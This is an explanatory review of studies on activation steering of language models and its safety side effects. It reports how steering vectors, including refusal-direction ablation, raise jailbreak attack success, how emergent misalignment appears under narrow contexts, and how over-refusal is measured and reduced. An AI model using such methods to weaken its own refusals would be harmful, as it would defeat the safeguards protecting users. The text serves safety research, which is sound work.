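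The search for b did not use three of the jailbreak methods: GCG, which optimises strings of characters; AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts; and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The correction also worked against these. At a multiplier of 1.5, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen-14B by 47.7 points on average, while the corrected vectors raised it by 1.4. The change fell from +21.2 to −0.3 points for GCG and from +12.1 to +2.4 for PAIR.

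Averaged over the three traits, no corrected result was more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate, but individual traits varied more. With the corrected corrigibility vector at a multiplier of 1.5, Llama's attack success was above its unsteered rate by 12.5 points under prefix injection and 10.8 points under refusal suppression. The original vector's increases were much larger, at about 47 points. The search had used multipliers of only ±0.5 in this model, so a developer who steers harder should test the corrected vector again at that strength.

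The corrected vectors raised over-refusal by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and barely changed it on ordinary instructions. But constrained ablation did not fix other side effects. At a multiplier of 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2.

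Additional tests in Qwen-7B show that steering can weaken safety even when it barely changes the target trait. The original sycophancy vector raised mean attack success by 10.6 points while increasing sycophancy by less than 0.05 on the ten-point scale. After constrained ablation, attack success was 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. Li and Kasneci also tried removing the average of the directions they had found for the three main traits. With this method, steering still raised attack success by 4.7 points, so it seems that the direction to remove must be found separately for each steering vector.

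### Can the harm be separated from the trait?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can largely be separated from the part that produces the trait. As evidence, they cite a test that removed one, two, four or eight directions from Qwen-7B's power-seeking vector, with changes measured relative to the unsteered model.

| Directions removed | Attack success (points) | Trait score | Over-refusal (points) |
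|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| One | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| Two | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| Four | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| Eight | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing one direction gave the best overall balance. Removing a second lowered attack success further but reduced the intended effect by more than half. Li and Kasneci infer that removing more directions starts to remove the trait itself.

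Removing several directions from a fixed vector v subtracts one vector p, the projection of v onto the space they span. Removing only the direction of p subtracts the same p. One direction can therefore produce every corrected vector that eight can, and the differences in the table must come from how the search went. The test shows that one direction is enough in practice, but not that the harm occupies a single dimension.

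Depending on the choice of b, removal followed by rescaling can also turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away from it. Suppose again that (1, 0) is the refusal direction, and that v = (0, 1) has no overlap with it. Removing b = (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, 0.36), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), so the removal has added a strong push towards refusal. The limit on lost effect restricts such changes but doesn't rule them out.

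The Qwen results suggest that the method adds protection as well as removing the harm. Removing only the harm would return attack success to the unsteered rate, but Qwen-7B went from 24.5% unsteered to 15.7%. With the corrected vectors, the success of a role-play jailbreak called AIM fell by 11.2 points at a multiplier of +1 and by 28.8 at −1. A fixed push along one refusal direction alone would reduce attack success at one sign and increase it at the other, so the later layers must respond to the new vector non-linearly.

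The most direct test of separability is to drop the limits, which Li and Kasneci did for the corrigibility vector in Llama, again at a multiplier of 1.

| Version | Attack success (points) | Trait score | Over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Constrained ablation with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on over-refusal | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
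| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, the search found a vector that made the model refuse about half of the harmless test prompts and reversed the intended effect. Lowering the safety loss is therefore not enough to isolate a harmful component. The two limits keep the search away from vectors that make the model refuse more in general. Li and Kasneci describe the component as "tightly entangled" with the trait and with appropriate refusals.

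Still, the limits raised attack success by only 2.3 points. In this model, a vector can clearly produce corrigibility without most of the harm. This does not show that the original vector consists of a useful part and a harmful part. The increase could be larger in other models, since Llama's unsteered attack success was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

### Using the vector only during training

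Developers can also control a trait during fine-tuning, through preventative steering, instead of steering the finished model. They add the trait's vector while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards it.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy, with steering vectors of increasing strength. For hallucination, the strongest vector cut attack success on HarmBench from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination fell much less, and the models still showed it at 70% or more.

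Much of this gain probably came from preventing damage that the training data would otherwise have caused. Without any vector, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data but only 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. If the hallucination vector also reduces refusal, adding it during training could make the weights change less in that direction.

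The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed across benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench stayed at 48%. The score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests where lower is safer, fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only StrongREJECT would have concluded that the vector made the model safer. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

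## Steering for fewer refusals or stricter formatting, tested under attack

Many companies would like a model that stops refusing harmless questions or that reliably answers in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, whereas few would release one steered towards self-awareness or power-seeking. Before release, they would probably check that the steered model still does well on standard exams and still refuses plainly harmful requests. In one of the two studies below, these checks would mostly have missed the damage. In the other, the refusal check would usually have caught it.

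### Five ways to reduce over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They built their vectors from 256 training examples. The positive examples pair harmless prompts with helpful answers, and the negative examples pair dangerous-sounding harmless prompts with refusals. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they also included such requests, paired with refusals, among the positive examples.

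Four of the methods find a vector w from these examples and add αw to the activation:

- Difference in means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.
- Linear probing trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as w.
- The supervised steering vector comes from gradient descent, which adjusts w to make the answers in the positive examples more probable.
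- Rank-1 representation fine-tuning trains w for both purposes at once, and scales the addition by how strongly the activations already point along w.

The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, starts from two differences of averages. The false-refusal vector w_f is the average activation on dangerous-sounding harmless prompts minus the average on ordinary harmless ones. The true-refusal vector w_t is the average on harmful prompts minus the same ordinary average. The method then subtracts from w_f its overlap with w_t:

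w = w_f − λw_t(w_tᵀw_f)

The program removes the activation's component along w_t instead of adding the vector. If w_t has length one and λ = 1, the result is orthogonal to w_t. A smaller λ leaves some of that component in place. In principle, this stops false refusals without affecting true ones.

All five methods act at one layer and one token position, which Goyal and Daumé expected to disturb other behaviour as little as possible. Using separate validation prompts, they chose the layer, position and strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with over-refused prompts and compliance with harmful ones.

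### Safe on plain requests, weaker under jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, Goyal and Daumé put 100 harmful requests inside each of 25 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Llama Guard 2 classified the answers, and the safety score is the share it did not classify as harmful. Each cell below gives the unsteered model's score, then the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

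| Model | Over-refused prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84%, +4 to +10 | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68%, +16 to +32 | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63%, +9 to +18 | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and method, safety fell by about 1 point on plain requests and 16 points under jailbreaks. It fell under jailbreaks in all 20, but rose slightly on plain requests in nine. (The paper's text speaks of a 35% to 55% drop for Llama-3.1-8B, which is relative to the baseline of 55%.)

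A company that tested only plain requests might have noticed four of the 20, which lost 7 to 10 points. The others lost at most 4. With exams, it would have noticed only the supervised vector in Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

The test on plain harmful requests was also a poor check because Goyal and Daumé had already selected settings that kept refusals of such requests high. A good score on new requests of the same kind mainly shows that the selection worked. The same caution applies to He and colleagues' correction at the unembedding.

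Including harmful requests in the data used to build the vectors helped very little against jailbreaks. When Goyal and Daumé rebuilt the four additive vectors without those requests, the average loss under jailbreaks was 19 points instead of 16. Nearly all of that difference came from the supervised vector, for which the loss was 12 points with the harmful requests and 22 without them. For the other three methods, the average loss was 17 points either way. But the harmful requests also stopped the supervised vector from reducing over-refusal. With that vector, Llama-3.1-8B answered 21 points fewer of the hard over-refusal prompts in OR-Bench than it did unsteered, whereas with the version built without harmful requests it answered 32 points more.

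Orthogonalisation had a somewhat better trade-off between effect and safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of those hard prompts answered from 43% to 100%, more than any other method, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. One likely reason is that w_t came from plain harmful requests, so orthogonality to it gives no particular protection against disguised ones.

The same pattern appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer from a supplied document rather than from memory, which is meant to reduce one kind of hallucination. If the document stated that Duke won a 1994 basketball championship, the steered model should answer Duke, even if it had learned otherwise. Steering worked in all four models, with gains of 8 to 27 points, and accuracy without any document changed by at most 7 points. But when the document was about a different year's championship, accuracy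 fell by 10 to 25 points, to close to zero in some cases. This failure is less surprising, because relying on a misleading document is close to what the vector was meant to encourage.

### Vectors for compliance and JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two vectors from harmless data alone and tested them in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, pairing each with a short refusal and a short agreeable opening. The vector is the main direction along which the activations for the two kinds of opening differ. The procedure comes from conditional steering, which steers only prompts of a chosen type, but they steered every prompt, at nine layers between 15 and 24.

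The JSON vector u is the average difference between activations on 400 questions with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, scaled to length one. It acts at a single layer, and its strength varies with the prompt:

h → h + (z̄ − uᵀh)u

Here z̄ is the average component along u of activations on prompts that ask for JSON. If z̄ is 8, the program adds 5u to an activation whose component is 3 and nothing to one whose component is already 8.

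Both vectors had their intended effects. Compliance steering lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% in Gemma, from 9% to 6% in Llama-2 and from 2% to 0% in Llama-3. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, first as written and then through an automated attack. The attack combines several persuasion strategies and revises each request based on the model's answers. The attacker could not see or change the steering. Each cell shows the attack success rate on plain requests, followed by the rate under attack.

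| Model | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 77.0% | 16.0% / 94.3% | 11.5% / 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% / 71.0% | 38.5% / 81.3% | 20.0% / 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.3% / 71.0% | 25.5% / 93.5% | 15.5% / 90.3% |

Steering increased the success rates of two weaker attacks on Llama-2 by smaller amounts. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time without steering, 20% with the compliance vector and 14% with the JSON vector. An attack that explores a branching set of rewrites succeeded 20%, 34% and 26% of the time. These tests used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increases amount to two and three requests. The highest success rate given in the paper's text is 99%, but the highest in its tables is 94.3%.

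In these three models, a plain safety test would have revealed the problem. The results probably differ from Goyal and Daumé's in large part because of how each team chose its settings. Goyal and Daumé looked for settings that kept refusals of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues chose the compliance vector's strength to get good answers to harmless prompts and few refusals on 100 harmful questions, so the vector was very unlikely to pass a plain safety test. It also acted at nine layers, while Goyal and Daumé's vectors acted at one.

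The JSON result is harder to dismiss because the researchers chose its layer only for how well the output parsed as JSON. But they did not compare it with a random vector of the same length. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors raised compliance by about 5 points in a related Llama model, so some of the 11.5 to 18 points could come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The size of the effect also depends on which classifier judges the responses. On harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points according to one classifier and by only 3 to 5 according to another. Their refusal rates for unsteered Llama-3 were also far apart, at 25% for one and 86% for the other.

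Results for two other models are closer to Goyal and Daumé's. Xiong and colleagues tested the compliance vector on 50 harmful requests in GPT-OSS-20B and in a version of Llama-3-8B with additional safety training. On plain requests, attack success rose from 0% to 6% (three requests) in GPT-OSS and from 0% to 2% (one request) in the Llama version. Many developers would attribute increases this small to chance. Under the persuasion attack, the success rate rose from 62% to 84% in GPT-OSS and from 52% to 70% in the Llama version.

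Xiong and colleagues also tried to account for safety by building a vector from 50 harmless prompts with agreeable openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, attack success on plain requests was 5% with this vector, compared with 36% with the ordinary compliance vector in the same test and 4% without steering. Under attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively. These results look much more encouraging than those from Goyal and Daumé's similar attempt. However, the model refused only 2% of harmless prompts without steering, and the new vector lowered that to 1%, so the test can't show whether the vector would still work in a model with a real over-refusal problem.

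The version of *Steering Externalities* for the ICML 2026 conference extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

### Early tokens and shifted activations

Xiong and colleagues made two measurements to explain the damage. They first took 125 harmful answers that another model had written to HarmBench requests and, at each token, used KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models. With both vectors, in Llama-3 and Gemma, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. This fits what Qi and colleagues found, that safety training mostly affects how an answer opens. A model that begins with an open JSON bracket is already past the point where "I cannot" would normally appear.

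KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the curves alone don't show that probability moved away from refusals. The evidence for that comes from example answers. The steered models opened with an agreeable phrase or a JSON structure where the unsteered models had refused.

In their second measurement, Xiong and colleagues examined how the model represents requests. They took activations at layer 30 of Llama-3, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, and drew a line separating harmful from harmless prompts. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts lay on the harmless side, and after JSON steering, 58.2% did. They conclude that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless.

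This is weak evidence, and the researchers call the plot qualitative. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so a line drawn in the plot need not match any boundary the model uses. The percentages also don't match the behaviour. They are nearly equal for the two vectors, but compliance steering led Llama-3 to answer almost twice as many plain harmful requests as JSON steering did.

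In Goyal and Daumé's plots, harmful requests with jailbreak text lie close to harmless ones, which suggests a related explanation for the jailbreak results. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that simple classifiers separated ordinary from malicious prompts accurately but did badly on over-refused ones. If over-refused and disguised harmful prompts both lie in the uncertain region between ordinary and malicious prompts, a vector can't easily move one without also moving the other.

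But an attack can succeed without making the request look harmless to the model. *J-Anchor* (2026) studied attacks on Llama-3.1-8B in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In the 383 successful cases, the refusal signal in the activations fell from 1.57 to 0.72 over that forced opening, while the harmfulness signal fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. Cao and colleagues found much the same after harmless fine-tuning. A steering vector could therefore make this kind of attack easier without changing how harmful the request appears to the model.

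### New damage or a smaller margin

Steering that weakens safety only under attack may slightly reduce the safety margin on every request, as in the threshold example in the first section. Or it may affect disguised requests differently from plain ones.

Even a uniform loss of safety could produce a large gap between the two tests. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of a harmful answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1 on every request. A plain request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer would go to 2.7%, an increase few tests would detect, while a jailbroken request at 50% would go to 73%.

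The table provides a rough check of this by converting Goyal and Daumé's safety scores into rates of harmful answers before and after steering. The scores are for the difference-in-means vector trained with harmful examples.

| Model | Plain requests | Change in log-odds | Jailbreak prompts | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% → 7% | +0.9 | 45% → 73% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 13% | +1.0 | 8% → 23% | +1.2 |
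| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% → 14% | +0.2 | 40% → 56% | +0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8% → 4% | −0.7 | 40% → 56% | +0.6 |

In the two Llama models, a shift of about the same size on every request would account for most of the result, and six of the eight other combinations of Llama model and method look similar. The same shift can therefore produce both a 4-point loss on plain requests and a 28-point loss under jailbreaks. It can't explain the Gemma results, because all five methods made Gemma slightly safer on plain requests and less safe under jailbreaks. Qwen falls in between. The rates on plain requests rest on a handful of harmful answers, so the Gemma result could partly be noise, but a uniform shift doesn't seem to fully explain the results in every model.

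Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for attacks, but their main results don't really support that. In Llama-3, the compliance vector raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by 3.4 on plain requests and by only 0.6 under attack. The attack may already remove the refusal openings that steering removes, leaving steering less to add. Results from their two additional models fit the description better, at least when measured in percentage points.

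Fine-tuning provides a clearer case of damage that a standard test can miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow task starts behaving harmfully in general. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3% were. That instruction only resembles the training data and isn't an attack. Another model was trained on recipes, of which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It also scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. These results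 show that a weight update can make harmful behaviour depend on a context nobody thought to test. They don't prove that steering vectors, which change activations, do the same.

The right test depends on which explanation is correct. If steering reduces the margin everywhere, a developer could detect the loss without any jailbreaks by measuring the probability of refusal on plain requests instead of counting refusals. If that probability fell from 99.9% to 98%, the answer would rarely change, but the chance of a response other than refusal would rise twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. Goyal and Daumé leave this kind of measurement to future work. It is worth making because *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows that two models can give identical answers when they always choose the most likely token, even though the probability of harmful text near those answers differs a hundredfold.

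If the damage appears only with certain prompts, measuring probabilities on plain requests won't detect it either, so the developer has to vary the prompts. Even then, averages can hide the problem. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got past the refusal. An attacker needs only one such version, so it makes sense to report how many requests have at least one version that gets past the refusal, as well as the average rate.

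Developers could also use jailbreak prompts to choose the vector or its strength, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not hold up against new attacks. Developers can check for this by keeping some types of attack out of the tuning and using them only for the final test, as Li and Kasneci did with three automated methods. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the attack tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

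## How steering one safety behaviour changes moral, political and social answers

*SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, tests whether a steered model also flatters its users more, excuses behaviour it used to condemn, or agrees with different political opinions, which are changes that jailbreak tests can't show. It applies five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and covers nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets.

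### Steered and watched behaviours

The researchers steer five behaviours, one at a time. They suppress refusal, so that the model answers harmful requests. The other four changes are improvements, which aim to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. Intrinsic hallucination is when an answer contradicts a document in the prompt, and extrinsic hallucination is when the model invents facts without any such document. Bias is implicit when the model relies on a stereotype to answer a question, and explicit when it agrees with a toxic statement about a group.

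In the main experiments they only watch the remaining four areas:

- Social behaviours are sycophancy, posing as a person, favouring the products of the model's own developer, and encouraging the user to become attached.
- Reasoning covers science questions and questions about long documents.
- Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions, tested with TruthfulQA, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rewording it.
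- Normative judgment covers moral dilemmas and political statements.

The researchers also measure each steered behaviour when steering another. When they steer against bias, for instance, they check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

Two formulas summarise each experiment. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closes, averaged over the datasets for the steered behaviour:

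effectiveness = average of (s′ − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is the score before steering and s′ is the score after. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 on a bias test has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, while one that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 has closed only a twelfth. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so a model with a perfect score is completely jailbroken.

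Entanglement is the researchers' measure of spillover. It is the root mean square change over the n datasets for everything else:

entanglement = √( Σ (s′ − s)² / n )

If the scores on three watched datasets move by 1, 2 and 10 points, entanglement is √((1 + 4 + 100) / 3) = √35, or about 5.9 points. This is higher than the plain average of 4.3 because squaring gives extra weight to the one large change.

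Squaring also discards the sign, so an improvement of 10 points counts as much as a loss of 10. The researchers therefore also calculate harmful and beneficial parts, whose squares add up to the square of the total. If the 10-point change in the example was an improvement and the other two were losses, the harmful part is √(5 / 3), or 1.3, and the beneficial part is √(100 / 3), or 5.8.

An early version of the work, *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), divided by n outside the square root, which gives 3.4 in the same example. Entanglement figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

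### The pattern of spillover

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined across the five methods and three main models. It leaves out political answers because neither direction of change counts as harm.

| Watched area | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgments | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
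| Hallucination | 3.2 | steered | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | steered |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | steered | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Some individual results were much worse than these averages. The largest drop in a social behaviour score was 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. The ICML 2026 abstract by Siu and colleagues gives smaller political shifts, of 21% and 19%.

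Most of the spillover was harmful. Of 990 changes in watched scores, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes.

The main exception was epistemic integrity when refusal was the target, where 70% of the changes were beneficial. Ablating the refusal direction made Llama and Qwen sneak less, possibly for the same reason that it damaged social behaviours. A model may soften an extreme opinion when rewording it for the same reason that it declines harmful requests, and telling a lonely user "I'm only an AI" is also a way of declining. Without refusal, the model would reword the opinion faithfully and act as the user's friend. Siu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the spillover is the intended reduction in refusal extending to other requests.

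In an additional experiment, the researchers steered the models towards better answers to the moral dilemmas, which also had side effects. Qwen hardly improved, Gemma improved moderately, and Llama improved by up to 21.2%. With two of the methods, Llama also contradicted supplied documents less often, but it invented more facts and showed more implicit and explicit bias.

Reasoning scores were the most stable. On the questions about long documents, no score changed by more than 6.1 points, but this test had little room to show damage because the unsteered Llama answered only 26.1% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

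### Discarding settings that change ordinary answers

For each method, the researchers tried many layers and strengths. They ran the model on ordinary harmless instructions with and without steering, compared the probabilities it gave to the first token of its answer, and discarded any setting where the KL divergence averaged above 0.1. From the remaining settings, they kept the one that worked best on validation prompts.

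Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering also became stronger. In Llama, one method's validation score against intrinsic hallucination rose from 0.43 to 0.65, and with the same method, the share of harmful validation requests the model answered rose from 1.2% to 57.8%. In Gemma, no setting for ablating the refusal direction passed the filter, so the main results omit that experiment.

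The filter rarely affected bias steering. In 28 of the 30 combinations of model, method and kind of bias, the search chose the same layer and strength with and without it. The filter can only remove spillover that appears in the first token of an answer to an ordinary instruction, so a vector that changes a model's answers about taxes but not how it begins a recipe would pass.

### Conditional steering

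Conditional steering applies the vector only to some prompts. The program measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a condition vector, and steers if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. With one method for suppressing refusal in Llama, for example, the program steered when the similarity was above 0.139, so a political question with a lower similarity would get the unsteered model's answer.

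The researchers used this in place of the filter. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models, and entanglement was closer to the filtered level. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than filtered or unfiltered steering, and entanglement rose only slightly.

Conditional steering did badly for bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions they used to set the threshold, so the steering switches on too often. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because the conditions for implicit bias recognised their target prompts no worse than those for hallucination did. They measured this with an F1 score, which combines missed prompts and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. Averaged over models and methods, F1 was 0.97 for refusal, 0.90 for implicit bias, 0.89 for intrinsic hallucination and 0.83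 for extrinsic hallucination.

Another possibility is that these conditions detected the multiple-choice format rather than implicit bias. The implicit bias prompts are multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary instructions are mostly open-ended, so a condition that detected only the format could separate the two well. It would then also switch on for multiple-choice questions about morality, politics and science.

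Conditional steering also had serious side effects when used against intrinsic hallucination in Llama. The model became partly jailbroken, much more explicitly biased and less moral. The conditions for applying the vector had F1 scores as low as 0.72, so the vector may have acted on many prompts unrelated to supplied documents.

A condition on when to steer helps only if the model represents the prompts that need steering differently from those that steering would damage. This is harder to achieve for a vector against over-refusal because, as Goyal and Daumé found, disguised harmful requests lie close to harmless ones in the model's representations.

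### Comparing where the methods act

The five methods differ in where they act, but also in how they find a direction and what they do with it.

| Method | Layers | Tokens | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | all | all | removes the component along the direction |
| Affine concept editing | one | all | sets the component to a typical value |
| Contrastive activation addition | one | after the user's prompt | adds a vector |
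| Principal component analysis (PCA) | one | all | adds a vector |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | several | all | adds a vector at each |

Affine concept editing is a milder form of ablation. Suppose an activation has a component of 8 along the refusal direction, and the average for harmless prompts is 2. Ablation sets the component to 0, a value the model may rarely produce, while affine editing sets it to 2.

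The three additive methods caused little spillover when the target was refusal, but this is not evidence that they are safer, because they mostly failed to suppress refusal. With the filter on, none of them made any of the three main models answer more than 6.6% of the harmful validation requests. The researchers scaled every direction to length one and multiplied it by a whole number from −3 to 3, so the added vector was never longer than 3. In Qwen and Gemma, even the strongest setting had almost no effect on refusals, with or without the filter. The refusal averages in the spillover table include these three methods along with two that worked, so they understate the spillover from successfully suppressing refusal.

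Comparing ablation with affine editing is more informative. Both methods build the direction by subtracting average activations, and both suppress refusal, but ablation acts at every layer and affine editing at only one. Siu and colleagues publish the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The share of harmful validation requests that the model answers, divided by this ratio, gives a rough estimate of entanglement.

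| Model | Ablation: answered / entanglement | Affine editing: answered / entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.5% / 16 points | 53.0% / 13 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.7% / 9 points | 71.1% / 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% / 17 points | 60.8% / 6 points |

In the 3B model the two methods were equally effective, and acting at every layer caused only slightly more spillover than acting at one. In the 7B model, affine editing caused far less spillover but suppressed refusal less. It isn't clear how much the weaker effect, the use of one layer and the milder operation each contributed to the lower spillover.

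Two methods can also act at nearly the same layer and have opposite side effects, so knowing the layer is not enough to predict them. In the search for settings that stop Llama from inventing facts, the chosen layer was 16 for contrastive activation addition and 14 for PCA, both with a strength of 2. PCA also made Llama contradict supplied documents less often, while contrastive activation addition made it do so more often. The methods act on different tokens, which could contribute to this difference, but their directions differ as well.

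None of these experiments compares the middle of the network with its ends. The search covered only layers between 25% and 80% of the way through each model, and no method acted on the logits.

### Possible causes

Siu and colleagues do not name a cause for the spillover. They measured what the models wrote, and the spillover varied with the combination of model, method and target in no clear pattern. Superposition is one possible explanation, but they mention it only when reviewing earlier work.

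Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. For example, suppose that willingness to answer, moral disapproval and candour towards the user lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so adding a vector of length 2 along willingness unintentionally lowers the reading of each of the other two by 1. Another model may arrange the same features differently, which could explain why the same method of building a steering vector moves political answers left in one model and right in another.

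Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so two features can be very nearly at right angles. Researchers would have to measure whether the remaining overlaps are large enough to cause spillover. They could find a direction for each watched behaviour and check whether its overlap with the steering vector predicts the change in score. Li and colleagues found that this overlap predicted well how trait vectors affected refusal, but removing the overlap undid only a small part of the change.

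It may also be hard to tell which features a steering vector contains. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used four methods to build steering vectors for 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, then broke the vectors down into the features of sparse autoencoders. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoders' features could be at fault instead of the vectors, but either way the list of features in a vector is a poor guide to what the vector will do.

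*SteeringControl* suggested instead that several behaviours share the mechanism that interprets the prompt. If a single estimate of what the user wants determines both whether a model refuses and how much it agrees, a vector that disturbs this estimate will change both. This could happen even if the directions for refusal and sycophancy were at right angles. Choosing a vector with less overlap would therefore help if overlapping directions were the cause, but perhaps not if the cause were a shared mechanism.

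### How well the tests measure values

The political results are the least certain. The test presents a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement and asks the model which one it agrees with. In the standard experiments, Llama gave no valid answer to 66.7% of these questions, Gemma to 35.1% and Qwen to 0.1%. *SteeringControl* left out Llama's political results because, with so many invalid answers, the differences reflected the format of its answers more than its views.

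The later version keeps these results but scores them by which answer letter has the higher probability, regardless of what the model writes. Suppose a model assigns 0.03% to the letter for the left-leaning statement, 0.02% to the other letter, and nearly all the rest to sentences such as "I don't have political opinions". This would count as a left-leaning answer, and a tiny disturbance could make it right-leaning. Llama and Gemma, whose answers moved in opposite directions, are also the two models that often declined to choose. Their shifts may reflect a change in leaning, but they aren't evidence that users would see different political answers.

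The models nearly always gave a valid answer to the moral dilemmas, but they had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. A vector that made a model favour one answer option regardless of the story could lower its score as much as a real change in moral judgment would. Asking for a short explanation or reversing the options would help distinguish the two causes.

For social behaviours, GPT-4o judged model answers of up to 64 tokens. Each test has only about 110 prompts, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.9 points. GPT-4o's agreement with people averages 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends rather than precise measurements. A drop of 76% is far too large for judging errors to explain, but differences of two or three points between methods mean little.

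### What carries over to harmless aims

Suppressing refusal caused the largest spillover, but few developers would do that on purpose, and the result doesn't show how much steering towards a cheerful tone or a format would spill over. Vectors against hallucination and bias are a better guide. Their effects on social behaviours and moral judgments were roughly a third to two thirds as large, but they also changed their target behaviours less. Bias steering never closed more than a fifth of the remaining gap, so stronger vectors for the same purpose might have spilled over more.

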